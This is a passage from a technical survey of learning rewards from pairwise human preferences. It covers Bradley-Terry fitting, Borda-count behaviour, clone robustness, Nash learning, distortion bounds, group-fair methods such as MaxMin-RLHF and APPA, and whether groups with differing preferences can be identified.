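However, *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) proves that if a single Bradley-Terry reward describes everyone, any way of sampling pairs leads to the same optimal reward, up to an added constant, provided that every pair has some chance of appearing. The paper also warns that the method could have trouble with annotators who hold diverse viewpoints. Pukdee and colleagues need no assumption about missing pairs, but they guarantee correct predictions only for pairs that are compared in the log.

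Sampling still affects precision. If two responses split 60/40, the standard error on their reward gap is about 0.09 with 500 direct comparisons and about 0.035 with 3,333. A team with too few of these comparisons can keep reducing the error by buying more. In the A, B, C example, however, a million comparisons at 90/5/5 would still give a gap of 0.35.

Pukdee and colleagues separated the two kinds of error in an experiment with two synthetic sets of preferences. Both sets had the same best-fitting reward, but only one followed the Bradley-Terry model. They fitted rewards to between 128 and 131,072 comparisons from each set. As the number of comparisons grew, the error in the learned reward fell at a similar rate in both cases, from about 0.25 to below 0.1. The average error in predicted preference probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points when Bradley-Terry held, but only from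 10.2 to 6.6 points when it did not. Pairs were sampled the same way throughout, so the experiment shows the error that remains with more data but doesn't test how the choice of logged responses changes the fitted reward.

To predict how precise a fit will be, they define the connectivity of a dataset. Take two candidate reward functions $f$ and $g$, and write $\Delta f$ for the gap that $f$ gives to a pair of responses. Connectivity is

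$$\lambda = \inf_{f,g} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{log}}\big[(\Delta f - \Delta g)^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{test}}[f - g]},$$

the smallest ratio between how much two candidates differ on the logged pairs and how much they differ on the responses that matter. If $\lambda$ is near zero, two rewards can agree on the log and disagree on those responses, so the log can't decide between them. Their bound on the error in the reward gaps is proportional to $1/\lambda$.

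They also measured this on real data. They trained a simple reward model on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets, then tested all four models on UltraFeedback prompts that another reward model had relabelled.

| Training data | Connectivity ($\times 10^{-4}$) | Typical reward gap | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | 3.30 | 10.8 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.85 | 10.5 | 74.8% |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 15.14 | 8.8 | 78.4% |
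| UltraFeedback | 8.96 | 11.3 | 82.2% |

The two safety datasets have low connectivity to these general-purpose prompts and the lowest accuracy. But HH-RLHF has almost four times the connectivity of PKU-SafeRLHF and no higher accuracy. There are only four datasets, and they also differ in topic and labelling, so they are weak evidence for any single explanation.

All of this theory treats frequencies as though each response appeared many times, which is rarely true. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward modelling with a chatbot leaderboard, where 130 models took part in over 1.7 million comparisons, or more than 26,000 each. In a typical preference dataset, each response appears in one comparison, so $N$ responses provide only $N/2$ comparisons, too few to estimate a separate reward for each response. Reward models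 instead score an embedding, a list of numbers that summarizes the text, so that a comparison involving one response also informs the rewards of similar responses. A, B and C should therefore be read as kinds of response, and the logging policy determines how common each kind is.

Sun and colleagues prove that such a model's predictions become accurate as the data grows. Their proof relies on the Bradley-Terry account of error, which generally fails when there are stable groups with different preferences. They also argue that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, since the exact differences in reward matter less when picking the best one. But in the A, B, C example, even the ranking depends on which responses were logged.

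### Average win rates and the Borda count

If the fitted reward depends on the mix of pairs, what does it measure? The simplest case is a log in which every pair is equally common. The matching condition for response $i$ is then

$$\sum_{j \neq i} p_{ij} = \sum_{j \neq i} \sigma(r_i - r_j).$$

If the fitted rewards of two responses $i$ and $k$ satisfy $r_i > r_k$, the model predicts that $i$ wins more often than $k$ against any third response $j$, because $\sigma(r_i - r_j) > \sigma(r_k - r_j)$. It also predicts that $i$ wins more often when the two are compared directly. The predicted average win rate is therefore higher for $i$. The fit makes each response's predicted average win rate equal to its observed one, so the fitted reward ranks responses by their observed average win rate.

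This is a voting rule known as the Borda count. Each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every rival the voter ranks lower. In the example, A gets 2 points from 60% of people and none from the rest, for an average of 1.2. B gets 1 point from 60% and 2 from 40%, for an average of 1.4, and C averages 0.4. These are the same totals as in the fitting conditions. B wins even though a majority prefers A to both B and C.

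Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the result for any hidden context, meaning anything that affects a judgment but is not an input to the reward model. This includes who the annotator was, which instructions they had, and their passing mistakes. The proof assumes unlimited data and equally common pairs. It also adds a small penalty on large rewards, because otherwise rewards would grow without limit whenever one response always wins.

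A response's win rate doesn't measure its average benefit, because a comparison records which response someone prefers but not by how much. In the Pell Grant case, suppose that reading about the grant lowers each richer student's utility by 1 and raises each poorer student's by 10. If 80% of the students are richer, the average effect is $0.2 \times 10 - 0.8 \times 1 = +1.2$, but the response that mentions the grant wins only 20% of the time. If the benefit to poorer students were 1 instead of 10, the average effect would be $-0.6$ and the votes would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. The fitted order usually does match average utility if hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every response, but stable groups with opposing preferences don't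 produce that kind of noise.

A synthetic test by Siththaranjan and colleagues shows how average utility and average win rate can differ. Each option is a number $a$ between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, its utility is $a$ for everyone. From 0.8 upwards, its utility is $2a$ for half the population and zero for the other half, so the average is still $a$. But the average win rate drops from 0.90 to 0.45 at $a = 0.8$, because half the population rejects the option. The learned reward followed the win rate closely.

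They found a more practical case in the HH-RLHF dataset, where some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They trained one reward model on each part and one on both, then used all three to score pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into giving harmful answers. The helpfulness model scored the harmful response higher in 52.4% of pairs, the harmlessness model in 3.7%, and the combined model in 25.1%. This doesn't test the Borda result directly, but it shows that a single reward model can fall between two standards when it has no record of which annotator used which.

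Siththaranjan and colleagues note that annotators can also sway the Borda count by misreporting their preferences. If just over a third of the people who like A best claimed to prefer C to B, B's total would fall below 1.2 and A would win. Annotators would need to know or guess how others vote, which is unlikely among anonymous crowdworkers but easier for an organized group rating a public chatbot.

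Real logs don't contain every pair equally often, so the plain Borda count is only a special case. When both responses are drawn independently from a logging policy $\pi$, the same derivation works with each opponent $j$ weighted by $\pi(j)$. The fitted reward then ranks responses by $P(y \succ \pi)$, their win rate against that policy. When the pairing is not independent, the reward may not follow even this ranking, since a response can have a high win rate in the logs just because it was compared mostly with weak opponents.

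### Near-duplicate responses

The 90/5/5 mix could also come from a log of 37 different texts, all equally common, with 18 versions of A, 18 of B and one of C. The eighteenth rewording of A adds almost no information about what people want, but it changes the average win rate of every response that people compare with it. A language model that repeats the same few ideas will produce many such rewordings.

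In social choice theory, the study of voting rules, a rule satisfies independence of clones if adding a copy of a candidate doesn't change who wins, apart from possible swaps among the copies. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, adapt this to reward learning. They call an algorithm robust to approximate clones if adding a response close enough to an existing one changes the learned rewards by as little as you like. They then show that the standard fit, with its usual penalty on large rewards, is not robust even to exact clones.

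Their counterexample has three responses and three groups of people that make up 40%, 30% and 30% of the population. Each group follows a Bradley-Terry model, but the groups rank the responses differently. On average, $a$ beats $b$ 64% of the time, $b$ beats $c$ 64%, and $c$ beats $a$ 55%. The table shows the sum of each response's win rates, counting 0.5 for a comparison with itself.

| Response | Total before cloning | Total after cloning $c$ |
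| --- | --- | --- |
| $a$ | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| $b$ | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| $c$ | 1.41 | 1.91 |

The copy of $c$ adds 0.64 to $b$'s total but only 0.45 to $a$'s, so $b$ overtakes $a$. Someone could therefore make $b$ win by adding paraphrases of $c$ to the pool, without influencing any judgments.

To correct this, Procaccia and colleagues give each response a weight according to how unusual it is. They represent responses as points in a space $\mathcal{S}$ of possible responses, typically using text embeddings. The weight $w(y)$ is the fraction of $\mathcal{S}$ that lies closer to $y$ than to any other response in the dataset. The weighted fit minimises

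$$-\sum_{y,y'} w(y)\,w(y')\,p_{yy'} \log \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y w(y)\,r(y)^2,$$

where $\lambda$ now stands for the strength of the penalty. This ranks responses by a weighted average win rate, in which a win over a response counts in proportion to that response's weight.

For example, let $\mathcal{S}$ be the unit square, with responses at the corners $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$. Their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third response at $(0.9, 1)$ lowers the first two weights only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The third response and its near-copy share the remaining 0.42, most of which goes to the copy, so together they have about as much weight as the third response had alone.

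Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted fit is robust to approximate clones. For any dataset and any tolerance, a response added close enough to an existing one changes no existing reward by more than the tolerance and gets nearly the same reward as the response it copies. The proof assumes that nobody's reward changes abruptly between nearby points, that the log includes comparisons of every pair of responses, and that the observed win rates equal the true ones. It doesn't give the required distance for a particular dataset.

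Procaccia and colleagues also ran a small case study with the prompt "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard fit, romance had the highest average reward on the original data, but art had the highest after near-copies were added. The weighted fit gave roughly the same rewards on both datasets, even though each response had only one comparison, which is outside the conditions of the proof. They chose the setting to expose the problem, and they say it doesn't show how common near-copies are in practice.

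The weights depend on how similarity is measured. A reply that recommends a treatment and one that advises against it may share nearly all their words. If the embedding puts them close together, the method will treat them as near-duplicates even though people react to them in opposite ways. If the embedding puts an English answer far from its French translation, both will get full weight even though they make the same point.

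The learned reward also depends on the choice of $\mathcal{S}$. In the log of 37 texts, if short, medium and long answers each take up a third of the space, the weighted fit treats them as equally common and B leads by 0.31. If long answers take up only a tenth of the space and the others share the rest equally, A leads. The weighting stops repetition from deciding the outcome, but it gives some of that influence to whoever defines the space. In the Paris study, $\mathcal{S}$ was a cube in the embedding space, and other choices gave similar results. In general, however, there is no particular reason to expect a shape that is convenient to define to represent the answers that people might want.

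### Modelling pairs directly

If the trouble comes from reducing preferences to one number per response, one alternative is to model comparisons directly. Munos and colleagues propose a pairwise preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and predicts the share of people who prefer the first. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, it returns the true share for every pair that the log covers. In the A, B, C example, it returns 60%, 60% and 100%, whether the pairs are equally common or split 90/5/5. Adding a clone doesn't change the prediction for any existing pair either.

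This removes the dependence described by the theorem, but it leaves the choice of a response open. In the population that Procaccia and colleagues constructed, one majority prefers $a$ to $b$, another prefers $b$ to $c$, and a third prefers $c$ to $a$, so no response beats all the others. Choosing one requires a further rule, such as the Nash learning proposed by Munos and colleagues. The pairwise model also still merges people, so it can predict that 60% of them prefer one response to another, but not which ones.

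A pairwise model also needs data covering more pairs. A Bradley-Terry model can estimate the gap between A and C from comparisons of A with B and B with C, because it assumes that gaps add up. That assumption fails when people disagree, so a pairwise model can't rely on it. With ten kinds of response, nine well-chosen pairs are enough to connect them all in a Bradley-Terry model, but a pairwise model has to learn each of the 45 pairs separately. A neural network can generalize from similar pairs, but nothing guarantees that it will do so correctly, and Munos and colleagues acknowledge that when data is limited, the quality of its predictions still depends on how much similar data it has.

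In the 90/5/5 log, only 50 of 1,000 judgments compare A with C. If 30 of those 50 favour A, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 46% to 74%, so we can't be sure that a majority prefers A. To narrow the interval to five percentage points either side of the estimate, the team would need about 370 judgments on that pair, or more than 7,000 in total if it kept the same proportions.

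## Choosing one policy for people who disagree

A team that gives everyone the same model has to weigh one group's gain against another's loss, and the usual ways of doing this can produce different policies. The team would still have to decide what the policy should do for the minority even if a pairwise model predicted every vote correctly, or if the team knew every group's exact reward.

### Average, worst-off and Nash objectives

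For a fixed prompt, let $r_g(y)$ be the reward that group $g$ gets from response $y$, let $\eta_g$ be the group's share of the population, and let $J_g(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r_g(y)]$ be its average reward under policy $\pi$. The utilitarian objective is the highest average reward across the population:

$$\max_\pi \sum_g \eta_g\, J_g(\pi).$$

It counts a gain equally whoever receives it, so a large benefit to a few people can outweigh a small loss to many. The egalitarian objective looks only at the group that does worst:

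$$\max_\pi \min_g J_g(\pi).$$

Here a gain for one group doesn't count if another group has less. The formula doesn't contain $\eta_g$, so a group that makes up 1% of the population is treated the same as one that makes up 99%.

Nash learning needs only votes. If $p_{yy'}$ is again the share of people who prefer $y$ to $y'$, the objective is

$$\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi'), \qquad P(\pi \succ \pi') = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\,y'\sim\pi'}[p_{yy'}].$$

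The inner minimum selects the rival policy that does best against $\pi$. Two identical policies split the votes evenly, so no policy can guarantee more than 50% of the votes, and the Nash policy guarantees exactly 50%. Each person's vote counts once, no matter how much they care about the result.

If a majority prefers one response to each of the others, the Nash policy always gives that response. In the earlier example with short, medium and long answers, it always gives the short one, whatever the mix of pairs in the log. If majority preferences form a cycle, the policy randomizes among responses. For the cyclic population that Procaccia and colleagues constructed, it gives $a$ and $c$ about 42% of the time each and $b$ about 15%.

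### The three objectives applied to one population

Suppose that two groups value three possible responses as follows.

| Response | Group 1 (70%) | Group 2 (30%) | Average | Lowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Q | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| R | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |

The average favours P and the worst-off rule favours Q. If people nearly always vote for the response they value more, P beats both Q and R with 70% of the vote, so Nash learning also selects P.

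If the value of Q rises to 0.9 for both groups, its average is also 0.9, and the utilitarian objective switches to Q. Nash learning still selects P, because group 1 still slightly prefers P and the votes don't change. Compared with Q, P is worth 0.1 more to group 1 and 0.9 less to group 2.

This result depends on people voting almost without error. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people choose less consistently when two responses are close in value, so group 1 would split between P and Q while group 2 would nearly always choose Q. P wins only if group 1's members choose it more than about 71% of the time, since $0.7 \times 0.714 = 0.5$. Random error therefore makes the votes partly reflect how much people care.

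The worst-off rule can also select a lottery. If Q were worth only 0.4 to each group, the rule would toss a coin between P and R. Each group would then get 0.5 on average, although whichever response the coin picks is worth nothing to one of them. The KL penalty turns the other choices into lotteries too. With the original values, a reference policy that gives all three responses equally often, and $\beta = 0.1$, the average objective gives P about 72% of the time, Q 27% and R 1%.

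### Comparing one person's reward with another's

Averaging assumes that a unit of reward means the same for everyone. If group 2's values were three times as large (0, 1.8 and 3), the averages would become 0.7, 0.96 and 0.9, and Q would replace P as the choice. The worst-off rule needs reward levels to be comparable across groups, because it has to identify who has least. Adding 1 to all of group 2's original values changes none of its preferences, but the worst-off rule then selects P, which gives both groups 1. Nash learning doesn't require comparable units or levels.

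Preference data offers only a partial basis for these comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model sets a unit for each person by how consistently they choose. Suppose two people have the same amount at stake, but one picks the better response 95% of the time and the other, who is distracted, picks it 70% of the time. The fitted gaps between the two responses' scores are 2.94 and 0.85, so averaging them gives the careful person about three and a half times as much weight. The model doesn't fix a zero, because its predictions depend only on gaps.

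*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* argues that a single policy should maximise average reward, based on the fact that rewards have no fixed zero. Many sets of rewards predict the same choices, so the paper requires any rule for combining groups' rewards to rank responses the same way whichever set is used. Under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of the groups' rewards, possibly plus a constant, does this. The worst-off rule fails, as the earlier example with the added 1 showed. Maximising the product of the groups' rewards (which economists call Nash social welfare, and which is unrelated to Nash learning) also fails. Weighting groups by their population shares gives the average reward. Any other weights would count some people more than others, which the paper considers hard to justify in most cases.

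The argument shows which rules choice data can support, but it doesn't settle which rule is fair. A team with other evidence about who is badly off, such as interviews or measured outcomes, could still use the worst-off rule. The paper calls the choice of rule a social and policy question, and accepts that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

### Learning the average from votes

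*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* shows that with at least two responses and two types of user, no method can learn the ranking of responses by average reward across users from anonymous judgments. This extends the impossibility result of Siththaranjan and colleagues to any model in which choice probabilities vary continuously with reward.

Knowing that the same person made two judgments helps. Let $\Delta_u$ be the reward gap between two responses for a person of type $u$, $\bar\Delta$ the average gap, and $V$ the variance of the gaps across people. The share of votes for the first response is then roughly

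$$\mathbb{E}_u[\sigma(\Delta_u)] \approx \sigma(\bar\Delta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,V.$$

Standard DPO keeps only the first term, which is accurate when people hardly differ. The paper's corrected version adds the second term, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$. To estimate $V$, it trains a model to predict how often the same person prefers a given response in each of two comparisons. The two comparisons in the training data can be about different prompts, so nobody has to answer the same question twice. PRISM records which comparisons came from the same person, but the public HH-RLHF data doesn't.

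The correction is only approximate. Suppose 70% of people have a gap of $+1$ and 30% have a gap of $-3$. The average gap is $-0.2$, but the first response gets 52.6% of the votes. The variance $V$ is 3.36. At $\alpha = 1$, the value the theory suggests, the corrected model can predict a majority for the response with the lower reward only if $V$ exceeds 4, so it still ranks the wrong response first on this pair. At $\alpha = 2$, a gap of about $-0.16$ fits the votes, but so does a gap of $+1.6$. Strengths above 1 also worked better in the paper's own simulation.

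With one judgment from every type of user on every pair, a method can be consistent, meaning that with unlimited data it finds the policy with the highest average reward, allowing for the KL penalty. The method keeps only the pairs on which all types agree. With two types whose gaps are $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$,

$$\frac{P(\text{both prefer the first})}{P(\text{both prefer the second})} = \frac{\sigma(\Delta_1)\,\sigma(\Delta_2)}{\sigma(-\Delta_1)\,\sigma(-\Delta_2)} = e^{\Delta_1 + \Delta_2}.$$

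The unanimous votes therefore follow a Bradley-Terry model whose gap is the sum of the two types' gaps. This is twice the average gap, so DPO can learn the average after a change of scale. For example, if two equally common types have gaps of $+1$ and $-3$, the average gap is $-1$, which favours the second response, and so do 88% of the unanimous votes.

But this wastes a lot of data. The same two types would agree on only 29% of their judgments. If ten types were each evenly split on a pair, they would all agree about once in 512 attempts. The paper proves that with more than three types, any consistent loss that trains the policy directly in this way has to discard every judgment on which the types disagree.

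An experiment in the paper fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on HH-RLHF prompts and responses, labeled by three simulated types of user who wanted long, short or medium-length text. Training on unanimous labels raised agreement with the true average reward from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models and from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO. The simulation resampled the three users' votes on each pair until they agreed, so every pair supplied a usable label and the comparison did not account for discarded judgments. For real data, the paper suggests the less wasteful method of fitting a separate reward model for each type, averaging their scores, and relabeling the pairs before running DPO.

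### How far a policy can fall short of the best average

If anonymous votes can't identify the policy with the highest average, how bad can the result be? Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this with a ratio from voting theory. Each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma(\gamma(u(y) - u(y')))$, where $\gamma$ sets how reliably people choose what they value more. If $U(\pi)$ is the population's average utility under $\pi$, and $\Pi$ is the set of policies within a given KL distance of the reference policy, the distortion of a method is

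$$\sup \frac{\max_{\pi\in\Pi} U(\pi)}{U(\hat\pi)},$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the policy that the method learns from unlimited data and the supremum covers all populations, reference policies and KL limits. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that people could get half the average utility that was available.

Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose that people choose their least favourite response over their favourite 1% of the time, which corresponds to $\gamma \approx 4.6$. About 19% of them value one special response at 1 and all others at 0, while the rest value the special response at 0 and all others at 0.1. Every comparison then splits 50/50. The special response has an average utility of 0.19 and the others 0.08, but the votes contain no clue about which response is special, and with many responses a guess is almost certain to miss it. Gölz and colleagues prove that when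 each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\gamma}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\gamma}}{1-e^{-\gamma}},$$

which is about 2.34 at $\gamma = 4.6$.

Nash learning achieves this bound, and the proof is short. Over the range of possible utilities, straight lines bound the logistic curve, so the expected share of votes satisfies

$$P(\pi \succ \pi') - \tfrac{1}{2} \le \gamma\left(\tfrac{1}{4}U(\pi) - \ell\, U(\pi')\right), \qquad \ell = \frac{\sigma(\gamma) - \frac{1}{2}}{\gamma}.$$

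Let $\pi$ be the Nash policy and $\pi'$ the allowed policy with the highest average utility. The Nash policy gets at least half the votes against any allowed rival, so the left side can't be negative. Therefore $U(\pi')/U(\pi) \le 1/(4\ell)$, which equals the bound. In the P, Q, R example with Q at 0.9 and near-certain votes, Nash learning's actual ratio is $0.9/0.7 \approx 1.29$.

RLHF and DPO have the same distortion in this analysis, and it is worse than Nash learning's. For large $\gamma$:

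| Method | Any policy allowed | Policy must stay near the reference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best possible, one comparison per person | About $\gamma/2$ | About $\gamma/2$ |
| Nash learning | About $\gamma/2$ | About $\gamma/2$ |
| RLHF and DPO | At least about $\gamma$, at most of order $\gamma^2$ | Can grow exponentially in $\gamma$ |

The exponential growth comes from a mismatch between the logging policy and the reference policy. Take $\gamma \approx 4.6$ again and three responses. Suppose 95% of people value $c$ at 1, $a$ at 0.22 and $b$ at 0, while the other 5% value $b$ at 1 and both $a$ and $c$ at 0. The logging policy produces $c$ 99 times as often as either $a$ or $b$, but the reference policy almost never produces $c$, and the KL limit keeps the trained policy from doing so. That leaves $a$ and $b$. About 70% of people prefer $a$ to $b$, and $a$ has an average utility of 0.21, against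 0.05 for $b$. But nearly all the logged comparisons are with $c$, and $b$ wins 5.9% of its comparisons with $c$, while $a$ wins 5.0%. The fitted reward is therefore higher for $b$, so RLHF selects $b$ even though it has only about a quarter of the average utility of $a$.

This follows from the dependence on logged responses that Munos and colleagues proved. It can be worse when the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently. Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF's distortion then has no upper limit for any $\gamma$. Smaller changes in the mix of responses also matter on realistic preferences. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* used estimated group rewards for 1,519 Pew survey questions and found that, for 306 of them, changing how often each alternative appeared could alter the ranking by win rate, which is the ranking DPO follows.

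RLHF is safer when the responses being compared come from the reference policy. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) report a later result by Oko and colleagues that RLHF's distortion grows only in proportion to $\gamma$ if both responses in each comparison come independently from the reference policy and training caps extreme fitted rewards. This gives a team that plans to use RLHF on people with different preferences a reason to collect comparisons of its own reference model's responses.

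Nash learning's bound holds for any mix of pairs, as long as every pair can appear in the log. Under Gölz and colleagues' guarantee for limited data, if the rarest response is half as frequent, the same accuracy requires roughly four times as many judgments.

A policy that does well on average can also serve one group badly. Brodkey and colleagues tested Nash learning on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, with one simulated comparison from each person in the training data. For each of six overlapping groups, defined by traits such as age and coffee expertise, they divided what the group could have got from its own best single policy by what it actually got, then took the highest ratio. This was 1.28 for Nash learning and 1.12 for serving the coffees at random, so training on the comparisons left the worst-served group further from its best policy than no training did. Nash learning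 did better than random choice, with ratios of 1.36 and 1.74, on six answers to "Why is the sky blue?", which a language model had rated in the role of 16 personas. But two of the answers were factually wrong, so random choice was an easy baseline to beat.

### Methods that protect the worst-served group

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, the best-known attempt to train for the worst-served group, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) first prove that a single reward must underserve some groups. A group's loss is the difference between the KL-penalised reward it gets from the RLHF policy and what it would get from a policy trained only for that group. This loss is at least proportional to $\epsilon(1 - \eta_g)$, where $\epsilon$ measures how far the group's preferences differ from everyone else's. The guaranteed loss is therefore largest for small groups with unusual preferences. In a test with film reviews,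 most people wanted positive text and a minority wanted short text, and the model learned to write positive reviews without keeping them short.

Their remedy first fits several reward models with an expectation-maximization algorithm, which alternates between assigning judgments to groups and refitting each group's reward. It then trains the policy on the egalitarian objective. *MPO* (2025) relates this objective to averaging by pointing out that the weights that minimize a policy's weighted average put all the weight on the worst-served group. In the original P, Q, R example, the worst-off rule selects the same response as an average that gives group 2 a weight between 40% and 60% instead of its actual 30%.

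MaxMin-RLHF also produces a single policy, so it can't remove the shortfall its theorem describes. Q leaves each group 0.4 below its favourite. MaxMin-RLHF also needs more than anonymous votes. If an algorithm could always recover the groups and their rewards from such votes, it could also compute the average reward, which is impossible from those votes alone. In practice, the method has to link judgments by the same person or make further assumptions about the groups.

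Group Robust Preference Optimization, which Ramesh and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies the same idea to DPO. The policy receives a group label along with the prompt, and training minimises the largest loss of any group,

$$\min_\pi \max_g \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}^{(g)}(\pi),$$

by shifting weight towards groups whose loss is high. Brodkey and colleagues object that a group's loss doesn't show how much better the policy could do for it. Suppose that on every pair, one group splits 55/45 and another 95/5. The lowest possible losses are 0.69 and 0.20. If the current losses are 0.69 and 0.50, the method concentrates on the first group, where nothing can improve, and neglects the second, where a lot could.

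### APPA

Training only on the worst-served group at each step also discards what the other groups' rewards could contribute. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, keep every group in the calculation but give more weight to those that have done badly so far. Their setting is federated, meaning that each group keeps its preference data to itself. In each round of training:

1. The server samples responses from the policy and sends them to all $N$ groups.
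2. Each group scores the responses from 0 to 1 with its own preference predictor and returns the scores $r_g$.
3. The server gives each group a weight based on its past scores $h_g$:
$$\omega_g = \frac{e^{(1-h_g)/0.1}}{\sum_{g'} e^{(1-h_{g'})/0.1}}.$$
4. The server combines the scores for each response into one reward, $\log\big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_g e^{\omega_g r_g}\big)$, and updates the policy with PPO.
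5. The server updates each group's history to $0.8\,h_g + 0.2\,\bar r_g$, where $\bar r_g$ is the group's average score in this round.

If two groups have histories of 0.6 and 0.7, the group at 0.6 gets a weight of 73% and the other gets 27%. As the lagging group catches up, its weight falls. The protection comes from these weights, not from the logarithm in step 4. When two groups have equal weights, the logarithm gives slightly more influence on the update to the one with the higher current score.

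APPA switches to a plain average when the groups' scores are nearly equal, as measured by a fairness index. The index is the average over questions of $1/(1+v^2)$, where $v$ is the standard deviation of the groups' scores divided by their mean. APPA switches when the index reaches 0.99, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 10% of the mean. The index measures only equality, so it would also be 1 if the policy served every group equally badly.

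Srewa and colleagues tested three small models, with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters, on multiple-choice opinion surveys. The groups are countries in GlobalQA, which has 2,554 questions, and US demographic groups in OpinionQA. The models either predicted the share of people who would give each answer or ranked the answers by popularity. A group's score measures how closely the output matches that group's opinions, so all groups are scored on the same scale, but it doesn't measure how much anyone cares about a question.

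For Gemma-2-2B, each cell below gives the average score across groups and then the score of the worst-served group.

| Task | Plain average | Worst group only | APPA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Countries, shares | 0.839 / 0.812 | 0.834 / 0.808 | 0.861 / 0.843 |
| Countries, ranking | 0.469 / 0.359 | 0.475 / 0.420 | 0.511 / 0.461 |
| US groups, shares | 0.860 / 0.823 | 0.858 / 0.828 | 0.872 / 0.842 |
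| US groups, ranking | 0.518 / 0.309 | 0.500 / 0.312 | 0.503 / 0.315 |

APPA's largest gain over the plain average for the worst-served group was 28%, in the ranking task for countries. The results for US groups were less consistent. In the ranking task, training on the worst group alone gave that group a higher score than APPA did with Llama-3.2-3B (0.294 against 0.285) and Qwen3-0.6B (0.237 against 0.230). Gemma's worst-served group scored 0.318 before any reinforcement learning, higher than after training with any of the three methods. When the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, predicted shares for US groups, its average score was 0.780 with APPA and 0.823 with training on the worst group alone.

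APPA often beats worst-group training on the worst group's score, which is odd because no policy could score higher than one that maximised that score, at least on the training questions. The advantage must come partly from easier optimisation or better generalisation, so it isn't evidence that APPA's objective is fairer. Srewa and colleagues also report one figure per setting, without the variation between training runs, and some of the differences are less than 0.01.

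The groups' opinions in these tests are estimates. Few countries answered every survey question, so a model called PluralLLM predicts the missing answers, and the same predictions are used both to reward the policy in training and to test it. If PluralLLM's predictions for a country are wrong, APPA will train the policy towards the mistake and the evaluation will score that as a success. A country's score can also be high even if the policy serves some of its people badly, because the method protects only groups defined in advance.

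## Learning several rewards instead of one

A team could learn several rewards and give different users different responses, which avoids some of the trade-offs between groups. This only works if the team can tell from the logged judgments which different preferences exist. Anonymous pairs often don't contain enough information for this, even in unlimited numbers.

### Two populations with the same votes

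Suppose people choose among three responses, A, B and C, without error. In population I, half the people rank A over B over C, and half rank C over B over A. In population II, half rank B over A over C, and half rank C over A over B.

| Question | Population I | Population II |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A or B? | 50/50 | 50/50 |
| A or C? | 50/50 | 50/50 |
| B or C? | 50/50 | 50/50 |
| Which of the three is best? | A 50%, C 50% | B 50%, C 50% |
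| How many people choose B over both A and C? | None | 50% |

When each person anonymously compares one pair, the two populations produce identical data but need different treatment. In population I, B is everybody's second choice and would make a reasonable compromise. In population II, B is the favourite of one half and the last choice of the other, and the compromise is A.

The last two rows of the table show two ways to tell the populations apart. One is to link several judgments by the same person. The other is to ask people to choose from three responses at once, which works even if each person answers only one question. Anyone who would pick A over B, but wouldn't pick A when C is also available, must rank C first, A second and B third. So the share of people with that ranking is the share who choose A over B minus the share who choose A from all three. This is 50% − 50% = 0 in population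 I and 50% − 0 = 50% in population II. The same subtraction gives the share of each of the six possible rankings, if a random sample of the population answers each question.

### The identification result

Real choices contain errors, so the general result needs a model of them. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, describe each response by a list of $d$ features $\psi(x,y)$ and each person $u$ by a list of weights $b_u$, so that the reward is $r(x,y,u) = b_u \cdot \psi(x,y)$. If $G$ is the distribution of weights in the population, the share of people who choose $y_1$ from $n$ responses is

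$$P(y_1 \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_n) = \int \frac{e^{b\cdot\psi(x,y_1)}}{\sum_{i=1}^n e^{b\cdot\psi(x,y_i)}}\, dG(b).$$

$G$ is identified if no other distribution produces the same shares for every possible set of responses.

Pairwise votes do not identify $G$. Suppose half the population has weights $b$ and the other half has $-b$. If the reward gap between two responses is $z$ for the first half, it is $-z$ for the second, and the first response's share of the votes is $\frac{1}{2}\sigma(z) + \frac{1}{2}\sigma(-z) = \frac{1}{2}$. Every pair splits evenly whatever $b$ is, so we can't recover $b$ from the votes.

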